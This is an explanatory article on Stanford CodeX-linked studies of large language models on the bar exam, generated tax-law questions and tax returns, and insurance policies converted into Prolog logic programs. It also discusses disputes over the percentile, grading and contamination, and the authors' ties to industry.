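# Stanford CodeX research on large language models in legal practice

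## CodeX and the GPT-4 bar exam study

Stanford's law school and computer science department jointly run CodeX, the Stanford Center for Legal Informatics. Its work has three parts. In computational law, researchers express legal rules in a form that a computer can apply. Augmented legal practice covers tools that help lawyers, judges and the public, and legal analytics uses data and AI to describe legal systems and predict how they behave. Since 2023, people affiliated with the center have also tested large language models on the bar exam, tax questions and insurance contracts.

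Many of these people are fellows, a title that covers several arrangements. Roland Vogl, inviting applications for 2013–14, offered resident fellows one to two years at Stanford Law School. CodeX also takes current Stanford students as graduate fellows, and other fellows keep their jobs elsewhere. One fellow, who worked for the insurer AXA, proposed the center's first hackathon on law and language models, which drew about 150 people in May 2023, according to Stanford Law School's *CodeX Hosts First-Ever Hackathon Focused on Law and Large Language Models*. The center lists the projects of its non-residential fellows without endorsing them, according to a notice on one project page, CodeX's *Legal Order Automation*. A "CodeX study" is therefore the work of its authors, and the label does not mean that Stanford has endorsed it.

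A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that generates text in response to a written prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, while a few-shot prompt contains a few. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. Hallucination, a particular concern for lawyers, is output that is false, or that cites a source that does not exist or does not support the claim. Contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data, which can inflate its exam score.

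### How the researchers ran the exam

*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of this kind. It was first posted in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Daniel Martin Katz, a law professor at Chicago-Kent, and Michael Bommarito had already given the multiple-choice part of the exam to an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5. Its best result was 50.3%, short of a pass, and they predicted that a model would pass within 18 months. Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo joined them for the new study, which covered the whole exam.

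Most American states require law graduates to pass a bar exam before they can practice, and many use the Uniform Bar Exam, which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes. The exam takes twelve hours over two days and is scored out of 400 points. Half of the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and another 120 come from six half-hour essay questions. The remaining 80 come from the performance test, which has two 90-minute tasks. In each, the candidate uses a file of facts and a small library of legal materials to draft a document, such as a memo. There is generally no minimum score for any one part, so a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another.

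For the multiple-choice part, the researchers used the NCBE's full-length practice exam, which consists of official questions from past exams. They sent the questions to each model and graded the answers with a program. They repeated every combination of prompt and settings three times and reported the average of all runs, which is a fairer figure than the best-run result from their earlier work.

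The written questions came from the July 2022 exam. GPT-4 and ChatGPT, the older model that served as the main comparison, both gave fuller answers when they received one sub-question at a time, so the researchers split up the essay questions and lightly reworded each part into a complete sentence. They split the performance tasks the same way and moved the instructions to the end of the prompt, after the file and the library. Those materials were too long for the public version of ChatGPT, so OpenAI supplied a version that accepted longer text.

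Two of the four authors, a tenured law professor and a lawyer licensed in several jurisdictions, then read the essays together and agreed on a score out of six for each. They used the "representative good answers" that state bars publish from real candidates as a benchmark. They also showed samples to peers, who gave marks as high as theirs or higher. They graded the performance test in much the same way.

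Katz and colleagues guarded against contamination by asking OpenAI to check whether the exam questions were in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI reported that they were not. Outsiders cannot search that data, so this assurance depends on the company whose model was being tested.

### The score

| Part | Points available | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 | 157 | 116 |
| Essays | 120 | 84 | 60 |
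| Performance test | 80 | 56 | 37 |
| Total | 400 | 297 | 213 |

Each state sets its own pass mark. Alabama and Minnesota require 260, New York and Illinois require 266, and Arizona requires 273, the highest. GPT-4's total of about 297 would pass in every state, by about 24 points in Arizona, while ChatGPT would have failed in all of them.

GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and ChatGPT 49.2%. Human test-takers average about 68%, and guessing would give 25%. "GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" describes the difference between the two models as a 26% gain, but it is a gain of about 26 percentage points, which is an improvement of more than 50% over ChatGPT's score.

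GPT-4 beat the human average in five of the seven subjects. Its lead was wide in evidence (85.2% against 65%) and contracts (88.1% against 70%), comfortable in real property and criminal law, and slim in civil procedure (61.1% against 59%). It fell behind in constitutional law (69.4% against 72%) and torts (64.9% against 71%). The subject averages come from students on an NCBE study platform, so they are only a rough guide to performance on the actual exam. The prompts also asked GPT-4 to rank the answers, and the quality of its rankings varied by subject. The right answer was among its top two choices nearly 97% of the time in contracts, but it ranked the right answer last in roughly 15% of torts questions.

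GPT-4's written answers averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance test, and most states treat a 4 as a pass. ChatGPT averaged 3.0 on the essays and 2.8 on the performance test. GPT-4's essay marks ranged from 5.0 on evidence down to 3.5 on civil procedure. In a question about expert testimony, GPT-4 listed all four conditions of the federal rule that governs it, while ChatGPT omitted one and discussed a rule outside the question. GPT-4's worst answers contained plain errors of law. It miscalculated who should receive the assets of an invalid trust, got a question about federal jurisdiction wrong, and misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, which limits how far into the future an owner can control property.

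Katz and colleagues had expected the performance test to be harder for a model than the essays, because its tasks are set in invented jurisdictions whose law may differ from real law, and a candidate has to work only from the documents supplied. To their surprise, both models mostly kept to those documents.

### Where the 90th percentile came from

Headlines about GPT-4's bar exam result focused on its percentile ranking. When OpenAI launched the model on March 14, 2023, it said GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of test-takers. Stanford Law School and Illinois Tech, Katz's university, each published a piece titled *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* that gave the 90th percentile.

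In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) looked for the source of GPT-4's reported bar exam percentile. OpenAI's technical report includes references for the percentiles on other exams but not for the bar exam. Martínez found a footnote in the first draft of the Katz study in which Katz and his colleagues remarked in passing that GPT-4's score would approach the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent sitting.

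The NCBE publishes no such chart. Illinois published one for its own similar exam until it adopted the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019, and on its February 2019 chart a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. A high percentile is easier to reach in February, because most people who take the exam then have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The median score on the Illinois charts is about 264 in February and 282 in July.

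The Illinois chart for July puts GPT-4 at about the 68th percentile. July has its repeaters too, roughly 23% of candidates nationally, so Martínez also estimated where GPT-4 would stand among first-time takers. No one publishes that distribution. Martínez assumed a normal curve with a mean of 287.6, twice the official first-timer average of 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and worked out its spread from New York's pass mark and pass rate:

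σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the share of candidates who failed. To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez excluded every score below 270, the most common pass mark.

| Comparison group | Overall | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers (Illinois) | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
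| July takers (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

In the abstract, Martínez places GPT-4 at the 48th percentile among those who passed, but the results section gives the 45th. The lower figure fits the method better. About 31% of first-time test takers score below the passing mark of 270 and 62% score below GPT-4, so GPT-4 beats 31 of every 69 who pass, or 45%. In Martínez's conversion table, the 48th percentile corresponds to a score of 300.

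The 15th percentile on the written parts is the least reliable number in the table. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, which assumes that nobody could pass with weak essays and strong multiple-choice answers. Martínez concedes that this is implausible but expects the errors to even out across the two halves. The July figures don't require this assumption, and they are enough to refute the claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% among ordinary candidates.

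In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile and called it conservative, because they had discarded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither reason addresses the objection about repeat takers. Discarding high essay scores could make the score conservative, but it does not change the comparison group, and the July chart that Martínez used is also from before the pandemic, in 2018. Katz and Bommarito promised to clear up misunderstandings in the final version. The abstract of the published article compares the score with the states' pass marks and gives no percentile.

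### The grading, and Casetext

Martínez also tested the score itself. For the multiple-choice half, this meant running the exam 50 times, compared with 18 in the original study. GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, against 75.7% in the original. Its score depended on the wording of the prompt. It scored 70.9% when the prompt only asked it to answer the question and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 would still get about 150 points on this half, seven fewer than in the original study. Combined with the reported written marks, that would be enough to pass in every state.

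Nobody has confirmed the written half in this way. Official graders work from a detailed point sheet for each question. They are trained, and they first mark 30 essays blind until they give the same grades to work of the same quality. Katz and his co-author had no point sheet, reported no training in bar grading, and knew they were marking a machine's answers. They compared those answers with good answers that have no published score, so it is hard to know what mark an answer of similar quality deserves.

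The study's written points match a simple proportional conversion, since 4.2 is 70% of 6 and 84 is 70% of 120. Exam boards instead scale the written marks so that their average and spread match those of the multiple-choice scores, and a 4.2 might not convert to 70% under that procedure.

A small error in the written score would change GPT-4's ranking considerably. Martínez calculates that if the score were nine points lower, about a quarter of a mark on the six-point scale, GPT-4 would drop from the 48th to the 31st percentile of July takers on the written parts, and from the 42nd to the 24th among first-timers. The pass is much less sensitive, and Martínez accepts that only wildly inaccurate essay marks would undo it. GPT-4 would have to lose more than 27 points to fall below 270 overall. By simple proportion, the graders would need to have been too generous by about 0.8 of a mark on average.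 They gave ChatGPT's essays a 3.0, so an error of that size would put GPT-4's answers most of the way down to ChatGPT's level.

The authors' business ties also matter for the essay half of the exam. Arredondo was a CodeX fellow and also co-founder and chief innovation officer of Casetext, a legal AI company, and Gao worked there. The article lists both affiliations. According to LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023), Casetext had recently launched CoCounsel, an assistant for lawyers, and confirmed that it ran on GPT-4. CodeX and Casetext jointly announced the exam result as "a watershed moment." People from a company selling a GPT-4 product thus helped measure GPT-4's performance. This hardly matters for the multiple-choice half, because a program graded it and an outsider got the same result. The essay marks depended on the judgment of two authors, but they put every essay answer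 and grade online, so any reader can mark the essays again.

Arredondo told Stanford Law School that GPT-4 was the first model "smart enough" to power professional products, but that it was not sufficient by itself for professional use. He said the technology still needed a lawyer's oversight.

### What the exam leaves out

Passing the bar exam is weaker evidence of legal ability for a program than for a person. The exam tests general principles rather than the law of any particular state, as Martínez points out, and lawyers' work does not consist of answering multiple-choice questions. Human candidates also take the exam without books, while a model retains much of what it learned from an enormous amount of text. GPT-4 ranked lowest on the written parts, which look more like a lawyer's work.

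Even the performance test includes a packet with the relevant facts and law. Candidates don't have to question a client, search a database for the right case or check whether a later court has overruled it. A model therefore has few occasions to invent a case, which is one of the failures that would do the most harm in practice.

Bar questions also tend to point the candidate to the legal issue. In *Rethinking Generative AI's Performance on the Bar Exam* (2025), Barros, Moore and Barros-King compared GPT-4's answers to bar questions with its answers to a first-year property exam, which sets out a story and asks only what legal issues it raises. In one problem, a landowner sells a plot and, in the deed, tries to reserve a right of way across it for a neighbor. Most states let a seller reserve such a right only for herself.

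When asked to discuss the issues, GPT-4 listed general points about rights of way but missed the rule. It missed the rule again when asked whether the right of way was valid. When the researchers named the rule in the prompt, GPT-4 stated it correctly but reached the wrong conclusion. Barros and colleagues infer that GPT-4 did fairly well on the bar exam because the questions contain so many cues, and that the result reveals little about its ability to spot an issue unaided, which is where much legal work begins. The study was small and based on one course's exam, and in preliminary tests in August 2025, the newer GPT-5 did well on some of the tasks GPT-4 had failed. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports that OpenAI's o3 earned grades from B to A+ on law school finals that professors graded on the same curve as their students' exams.

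The NextGen exam is replacing the bar exam used in the study. Ten jurisdictions gave it in July 2026, according to the NCBE (2026), and the old exam ends in February 2028, according to ABA Journal's *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam*. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026), a press release from a company with a rival product, reports scores of 93.5% for ChatGPT 5.2, 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and 88.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 on what appears to be the same 200-question practice test that GPT-4 took. The questions may by now be in the models' training data.

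## John Nay's experiments on tax law and other legal tasks

In January 2023, two months before the GPT-4 bar exam result, John Nay of CodeX posted two papers on what OpenAI's models could do with legal material. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) gave a model the summary of a bill in Congress and a company's description of its business, and asked whether the bill might matter to the company. The model, text-davinci-003, got 75.1% of 485 cases right, while its immediate predecessor got 52.2%. The right answer was usually "no," so answering "no" every time would have scored 70.9%, only about 20 cases fewer than the newer model. The model also drafted letters to the sponsors of relevant bills. Its first letter for the drug maker Alkermes endorsed government negotiation of drug prices. After Nay told the model that the company wanted higher profits and should present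 its requests as serving broader aims, it wrote a letter requesting that negotiated prices reflect research and marketing costs. *LegalBench* (2023), a large set of legal tests, includes the bill-matching task.

Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, examined fiduciary duty, the obligation of a trustee or adviser to act in someone else's interest. Nay used text-davinci-003 to break just over 500 court opinions into steps, each with the circumstances, the action and the court's view of the action. Models then had to predict the court's view from the circumstances and the action. Text-davinci-003 scored 78%, its predecessor 73% and a small 2020 model 27%, against about 50% for always giving the same answer. Text-davinci-003 had also produced the answers used for scoring, which Nay planned to have paralegals check.

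Nay pursued this work because AI that understands law may be easier to govern. Nobody can list in advance everything an AI agent should avoid, but telling the agent to act as a fiduciary gives it a standard that courts have developed over many cases. For the same reason, Nay worried about AI lobbyists, since the law becomes a less reliable guide to what people want if AI systems shape legislation. Nay also founded Norm Ai, a legal and compliance company that joined CodeX as a corporate affiliate member to exchange research with the center, according to Law360's *Norm Ai Teams Up With Stanford University's CodeX*.

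### A tax exam written by a program

Nay, Karamardian and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in *Large language models as tax attorneys* (2024), which they first posted in 2023. The nine authors included the law professor Sarah Lawsky, then at Northwestern.

Nay and his coauthors chose tax law for four reasons. Most of the authority is in the Internal Revenue Code (the federal tax statutes, Title 26 of the US Code) and the Treasury regulations, so a search program has a fixed set of documents to work with. Many tax questions have one right answer, so they can be graded automatically. Answering tax questions also requires logic and arithmetic in addition to reading, and tax affects almost everyone.

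Contamination of training data with test questions was a real danger. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4, it demonstrated the model on a tax problem. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023) traced the problem's facts, word for word, to their own test set, which had been publicly available for download since 2020.

Nay and colleagues wrote code that generates new questions, so no model could have memorized the answers. The code picks names, facts and numbers at random, then produces a multiple-choice question, the correct answer, an explanation and a citation to the provision that determines the answer. The models had probably seen problems of the same form, though, because several of the rules are commonly taught in introductory tax courses.

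The code produced 100 questions of each of seven types. An appendix to the preprint *Large Language Models as Tax Attorneys* (Nay, Karamardian and colleagues, 2023) describes the types. In the table, "basis" is the amount, often the purchase price, that an owner subtracts from the sale price to find the taxable gain.

| Exam | Question type | What the model must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Regulations | Check the box | Whether a business can choose its tax status, and which status it gets |
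| Regulations | Restricted property, employee | The tax treatment of an employee paid in property that the employee may have to give back |
| Regulations | Part gift, part sale | The giver's gain or the recipient's basis |
| US Code | Restricted property, employer | The employer's deduction for such pay |
| US Code | Unrestricted property | The employee's gain on selling property received as pay |
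| US Code | Gifts, inheritances and part donations | The new owner's basis, or the donor's gain |
| US Code | Qualified business income | The size of the deduction under section 199A |

One question of the fourth type concerns Aurora, who starts work at Grasshopper, Inc. and buys shares for $15 each when they trade at $18. She must return them if she leaves within four years. When that restriction ends in 2027, the shares are worth $23, and she sells them in 2028 at $25. How much per share can Grasshopper deduct in 2027? Under section 83(a), Aurora's income is the value of the stock when the restriction ends, minus what she paid for it:

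$23 − $15 = $8

Section 83(h) lets the employer deduct the same amount, so the correct answer is $8, which GPT-4 chose. Some of the wrong options match likely mistakes, such as using the value on Aurora's first day ($3) or the sale price ($10).

In another example, Zahra dies and leaves Dylan property worth $41,000, for which her basis was $33,000. Dylan later sells it for $37,000. An heir's basis is the value at the date of death, so Dylan has a loss of $4,000. The options also include a gain of $4,000, which is the result of using Zahra's basis, but GPT-4 didn't make that mistake either.

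### Forty-one runs

The four models were davinci, from the GPT-3 family; text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model; gpt-3.5-turbo; and GPT-4. Each took the exam with four different amounts of legal help:

- no legal text at all;
- four passages that a search program had picked out;
- the correct provision, taken from the question's own citation;
- Lawsky's lecture notes on that type of question.

The search condition is a simple form of retrieval-augmented generation. Nay and colleagues split the Code and regulations into subsections and used a program to turn each one into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. They did the same with each question and retrieved the four subsections with the highest cosine similarity to it:

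similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's embedding and d is the subsection's. The score is highest when the two point in the same direction. The embedding program had been trained on scientific and other text but not on legal text.

Every combination of model and legal text ran with and without chain-of-thought prompting. The researchers also tried few-shot prompts with three solved questions of the same type and no legal text. In a final run, GPT-4 alone received the correct provision, the solved examples and the instruction to reason step by step. The reported total of 28,700 answers fits this design:

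(4 models × 4 text conditions × 2) + (4 few-shot models × 2) + 1 = 41 runs

41 runs × 700 questions = 28,700 answers

### What improved the answers

The choice of model made the most consistent difference to accuracy, with each new release scoring higher than the last on both exams. Chain-of-thought prompting did not reliably help the models as a group, but it helped GPT-4, both when given no legal text and when given the correct provision. Nay and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain level of ability before it benefits from chain-of-thought prompting.

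Better legal text helped only weakly across all the models. GPT-4, however, did clearly better with the correct provision than with the search results, and the researchers conclude that the search often missed the right passage. This could happen with Aurora's question, because the answer depends on two subsections of section 83 that the search treated as separate documents. Practicing lawyers have the same problem, since they also have to find the right provision themselves.

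Solved examples strongly helped GPT-4 but helped the weaker models less reliably. GPT-4's final run, which combined all the forms of help, gave the best result on both exams by a wide margin. Some of that gain may come from learning the exam's format through solved examples, which a lawyer wouldn't be given with a client's problem. In the published prompt for check-the-box questions, two of the three examples have essentially the same answer, that the business is a type of corporation that cannot choose its status.

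### How far the conclusions hold

Nay and colleagues conclude that LLMs can be highly accurate on tax law "but not yet at expert tax lawyer levels." The size of that gap is unknown because no lawyer took the exam. They assume that a professional would answer with "near-perfect accuracy," which seems fair for a specialist with the Code open and plenty of time, but less certain for a general practitioner working through hundreds of questions.

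The grading is a smaller concern. GPT-4 graded the answers, including its own, but it only had to compare the option a model chose with the correct one. Nay and colleagues describe a trial in which it made mistakes less than 1% of the time even on davinci's answers, which were the messiest. Davinci sometimes named several options, and GPT-4 occasionally gave those answers credit. Such errors would inflate the score of davinci, the oldest model, and make the improvement over time look slightly too small.

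The final run is harder to interpret because it included only GPT-4. It shows how well GPT-4 could do with a lot of help, but not whether gpt-3.5-turbo would have improved as much with the same help.

Nay and colleagues also suggest that legal understanding could be an "emergent" ability, one that appears abruptly once a model is large enough. Four models are weak evidence for this, especially since they differ in training method and in how much text they can read at once, as well as in size. Davinci can read about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and GPT-4 about 8,000, and the researchers sometimes had to cut the legal text to fit the smaller models. One would also expect steady improvement from one release to the next if the ability developed gradually.

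The exam is also narrow. A model that misunderstands one rule may miss most of the 100 questions that depend on it, so the 700 questions carry much less information than 700 independent questions would. Because the exam is multiple choice, a model gets full marks for a right answer even if its reasoning is bad. TaxEval, a newer test from the company Vals AI, grades the reasoning separately on 1,223 questions written by tax experts, according to *Thomson* (2026).

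### Later tests that write their own questions

Generating questions with code has become a useful way to find where models fail. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2024), in *BLT*, cite Nay's synthetic questions and use code to set much simpler tasks, such as copying out one numbered line of a witness's testimony. GPT-4o got this wrong 13% of the time on a page of 15 lines. Older models did much worse on longer texts. GPT-4's average score across the tasks, for example, fell from 92.5% in the version that fits within 4,000 tokens to 70.6% in the 8,000-token version.

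Lawsky later helped build a more demanding test, *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026), which generates problems about which property a bankrupt person can keep. The law protects some assets up to a limit, such as $4,450 in a motor vehicle. States have their own lists of protected assets, and which state's list applies depends on where the person lived in the 730 days before filing. Several assets may qualify for the same allowance, so the lawyer has to find the combination that protects the most value.

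Legal experts encoded the federal rules and those of five states, and labeled more than 500 assets with the exemptions that could cover them. The program assembles a case from these parts and describes it in English, using templates that a legal professional has checked. A solver then searches the legally valid allocations for the best one. The program can therefore keep producing new problems with answers, and can adjust one source of difficulty at a time.

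Servantez and colleagues tested 13 models on problems from a set of 9,765. They scored them by F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall R (the share of the right answers that it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives scores on the hardest task, the full allocation of exemptions to assets. A perfect score is 1. The first three models listed are reasoning models, LLMs trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

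| Model | Basic cases | Intermediate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.933 | 0.744 | 0.404 |
| o3 | 0.944 | 0.724 | 0.408 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.938 | 0.714 | 0.518 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.777 | 0.538 | 0.240 |

No model scored above 0.63 on any of the five tasks at the advanced level. GPT-5 lost only 0.034 when the number of assets rose from two to eight, so more assets alone did not explain the drop. A more complicated residential history had a larger effect, with every reasoning model losing at least 0.145 on choosing the applicable law when the number of past homes rose from three to four. Irrelevant details, such as a short stay in another state, had little effect on the strongest models in simple tasks but lowered their scores on the full allocation. Four of the six reasoning models got worse at calculating the unprotected value when the prompt supplied correct answers to earlier steps.

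These models date from 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do in late 2026. Servantez and colleagues also removed vague legal standards, such as whether the debtor reasonably needs an item, so that each problem had one correct answer. The problems are hard to reason through, but they don't test the judgment that real exemption disputes can require.

### Current models on tax

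The more recent *TaxCalcBench* (2025) tests whether models can calculate a personal tax return when given all the necessary information. Models from mid-2025 consistently used the wrong tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged eligibility.

In October 2026, *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026), a study with Stanford authors, tested much stronger models on the same kind of return. It counted a return as correct only if every line was right.

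| Model | Correct returns, unaided | Correct returns, with web search | Correct lines, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 89.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 84.4% |

Most lines were right, but a return is a chain of calculations, up to 30 in these forms, and an early mistake can make all the later results wrong. Even with web search, the best model got a third of the returns wrong. The description "not yet at expert level" therefore still applies to a model that works through a return line by line. Aurora's question is far easier than a whole return, so current models might well do much better on the 2023 exam.

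The conclusion changes if the model writes software first. GPT-6 got 95% of returns right when it turned the tax forms into a program in one pass, and 100% after correcting the program against a separate set of returns. Claude Opus 5.5 got 52.5% right in one pass and 95% after corrections. The comparison with unaided models is a little uncertain because Han and colleagues describe a test set of 51 returns, but the unaided percentages are consistent with 50 returns and the programs' percentages with 40. The unaided models and the programs may therefore not have been tested on exactly the same returns.

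Human work used as a reference can also contain errors. Han and colleagues compared 50 lines of a program by Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference program and found six errors in the model's version and one in the reference. The error in the reference gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

*SteuerLLM* (2026) tests a separate skill, written legal argument, using real tax exams from German universities that require exact citations and structured reasoning as well as correct figures. Specialized training and changes to a model's design mattered more on these exams than size alone, which is another reason to be careful about crediting size for the gains in Nay's study.

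Tax lawyers also devise ways to reduce a client's tax, and government lawyers try to anticipate them. Finding a new strategy normally takes expensive specialists a great deal of effort. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, came up with an apparently new tax-avoidance strategy, but that no model tested could produce workable strategies consistently.

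## Turning insurance contracts into logic programs

GPT-6 did far better on tax returns when it turned the forms into a program than when it worked through each return itself. People at CodeX had already spent several years applying the same idea to insurance. A computable contract is a contract written as a program that can determine, for example, whether a policy covers a claim. CodeX writes these contracts as logic programs, which consist of facts and rules in a language such as Prolog. The programmer states what must be true for the policy to pay, and an interpreter deduces whether it is true of a particular claim. Because each decision follows from specific rules and facts, a customer whose claim fails can find out which rule caused it to fail.

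Insurers already use computable contracts. *Comparative Perspectives on Deploying Computable Contracts* (Ma, Careme and Carlson, 2024) describes the systems at CodeX and at the insurer AXA. One AXA division uses computable contracts to check coverage for products that generate about 1.5 million claims a year. CodeX's system, the Insurance Analyst, is based on Cardinal Care, the health plan for Stanford students. It covers the plan's general conditions and a few complicated benefits, including infertility treatment. The campus health service worried that it would bear responsibility if the system misinformed students, so CodeX launched the system separately and presented it as research.

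Experts wrote the rules for Cardinal Care by hand. CodeX wants to let people check all their insurance in one place, which could require encoding hundreds or thousands of policies, far too many to do by hand. An LLM might do much of that work.

### One clause with two deadlines

In the workshop paper *Equitable Access to Justice* (2024), Kant, Kant and colleagues tried this on a simplified Chubb policy that pays a cash benefit for hospital stays. They compared GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1-preview. One clause requires the policyholder to have a wellness visit within six months of the policy's start and send the insurer written confirmation within seven. The policy stays in effect while this condition is "pending."

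O1-preview counted days from the start of the policy and encoded both limits:

condition met: 0 ≤ visit ≤ 183 and visit ≤ confirmation ≤ 213

policy in effect: hospital stay < 213, or condition met

Suppose a policyholder meets the policy's other requirements, such as paying the premium, has the visit on day 170, sends the confirmation on day 220 and goes into hospital on day 250. The stay comes after day 213, so the interpreter checks the condition. The visit was in time but the confirmation was a week late, so the claim fails, and anyone who follows the deduction can see why. GPT-4o encoded the six-month limit for the visit but no seven-month limit for the confirmation, so its program would miss the late confirmation. Its rule for the "pending" case also required the visit to have happened already, which defeats the purpose of the rule.

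Even o1-preview's program encodes one reading of a clause that is arguably ambiguous. It keeps the policy in effect until day 213, although a policyholder who has had no visit by day 183 can no longer meet the condition. Kant and colleagues read the clause the same way, but an insurer might argue that nothing was pending after day 183. A lawyer can at least find this reading in the program, and the researchers propose that attorneys review the generated rules.

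### Nine claims, three methods

In each of ten trials, both models wrote a program for the policy and then translated nine yes-or-no questions about claims into Prolog queries. o1-preview's programs decided 83% of the claims correctly, an average of 7.5 out of nine, while GPT-4o's decided 27% correctly. Four of GPT-4o's ten programs contained syntax errors and scored zero, but the six that ran averaged only 44%, so syntax errors explain only part of its low score.

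That study did not test the obvious alternative of giving the model the contract and asking whether it covers the claim. Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, using seven models and nine claims on the same policy. They also had the models write programs unaided, and then gave four models an expert's framework to build on. The table shows the share of claims decided correctly.

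| Model | Asked directly | Program, unaided | Program, with framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 0.88 | 0.89 | not tested |
| o1 | not tested | not tested | 1.00 |
| o3-mini | not tested | not tested | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.78 | 0.73 | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.56 | not tested |
| Mistral Large | 0.78 | 0.50 | not tested |
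| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.78 | 0.41 | not tested |

A score of 0.78 means seven of the nine claims were answered correctly. When asked directly, five models got the same two claims wrong in all ten trials. In one, the claimant is hospitalized after punching himself in the face to show off to friends. The policy pays only for sickness or accidental injury, so the answer key lists the claim as not covered. In the other, a police officer is hospitalized because his son bit him on the ankle. The policy excludes injuries that arise from police service, but the bite had nothing to do with his job, so the claim is covered.

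O1-preview answered the bite claim correctly in nine of ten trials when asked directly, and in all ten when it wrote a program. It got the punch claim wrong in nine of ten trials with each method. The answer key is debatable on the punch claim, because a man who punches himself on purpose may not intend an injury that needs a hospital. The test is so small that this one claim is worth 11 percentage points.

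Six of the seven models did worse when they wrote a program unaided. The seventh, o1-preview, gained 0.01, or about one answer in 90. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote the exclusions as if they applied only to a claimant who was both over the age limit and hurt in an excluded activity, when either is enough. GPT-4o sometimes passed the date of the claim to a rule that needed the claimant's age, and the number of claims it got right ranged from one to eight.

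GPT-4o's 0.60 is still more than double its score in the 2024 study, but some of that rise may come from the scoring. In 2024, GPT-4o's programs scored zero if they failed to run. In the later study, the generated programs often failed to run, and the researchers worked out by hand what those programs implied, though a customer would get no answer from them.

### What the expert's framework added

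In the third method, the prompt listed the facts every claim would contain, such as the reason for the hospital stay, and the model had to build its rules from them. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini each wrote five programs, and all 15 gave the correct result for every claim. DeepSeek-R1 left a parenthesis open in one of its programs and made different errors in another.

The framework probably helped a good deal, but the test also became easier because the researchers supplied the claims in Prolog, so the models no longer had to translate them. GPT-4o's own translations had often left out information that the program needed. Whoever translated the claim about the punch also had to enter a reason for the hospital stay, which may have settled whether the injury was accidental before the program ran. GPT-4o's rise from 0.60 to 1.00 therefore reflects both the framework and the supplied translations.

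The prompt for direct answering allowed only "Yes," "No" or "I do not know" and forbade any reasoning in the reply. Reasoning models still think before they reply, but GPT-4o and the other non-reasoning models could not work step by step, which had helped GPT-4 on Nay's tax exam. Their score of 0.78 may therefore understate what they could do.

A harder test used two infertility coverages from Cardinal Care. Kant and colleagues gave the models the text of each coverage, a description of the facts in a claim, and documentation for supporting rules that experts had written for the Insurance Analyst. They checked the resulting programs on 20 test cases from the Insurance Analyst's public code.

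| Model | Advanced reproductive technology | Comprehensive infertility |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| o3-mini | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.37 |

One passage concerns tests of FSH, a hormone that doctors measure to assess fertility. Women aged 39 or over need a result from the past six months. From age 40, every earlier result must also be below a set level, while for younger women only the latest one counts. GPT-4o's first program included the rule that starts at 40 but omitted the one that starts at 39. O1's first program included both. O3-mini took an exception for women with premature ovarian failure and applied it to everyone aged 40 or over, so its program would approve treatment that the plan doesn't cover.

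These coverages are better evidence than the nine claims because the text comes from a real plan and the logic is difficult enough to reveal differences between the models. The study shows that o1, which scored 0.95, was much better than the other three models at writing these programs. But the researchers never asked the models to decide these cases directly from the policy text, so the study doesn't show whether the programs do better than direct answers.

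The method also still depends on experts. In *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026) object that such a program can reason only about facts that the human-made framework includes. In their system for health plans, a model generates the list of facts as well as the rules. They report a 44% cut in the cost of running the model and a 4.5% improvement in F1. But much of the human work moved to training the system's search component, for which about 20 specialists in medical billing codes produced more than 1.8 million labeled examples.

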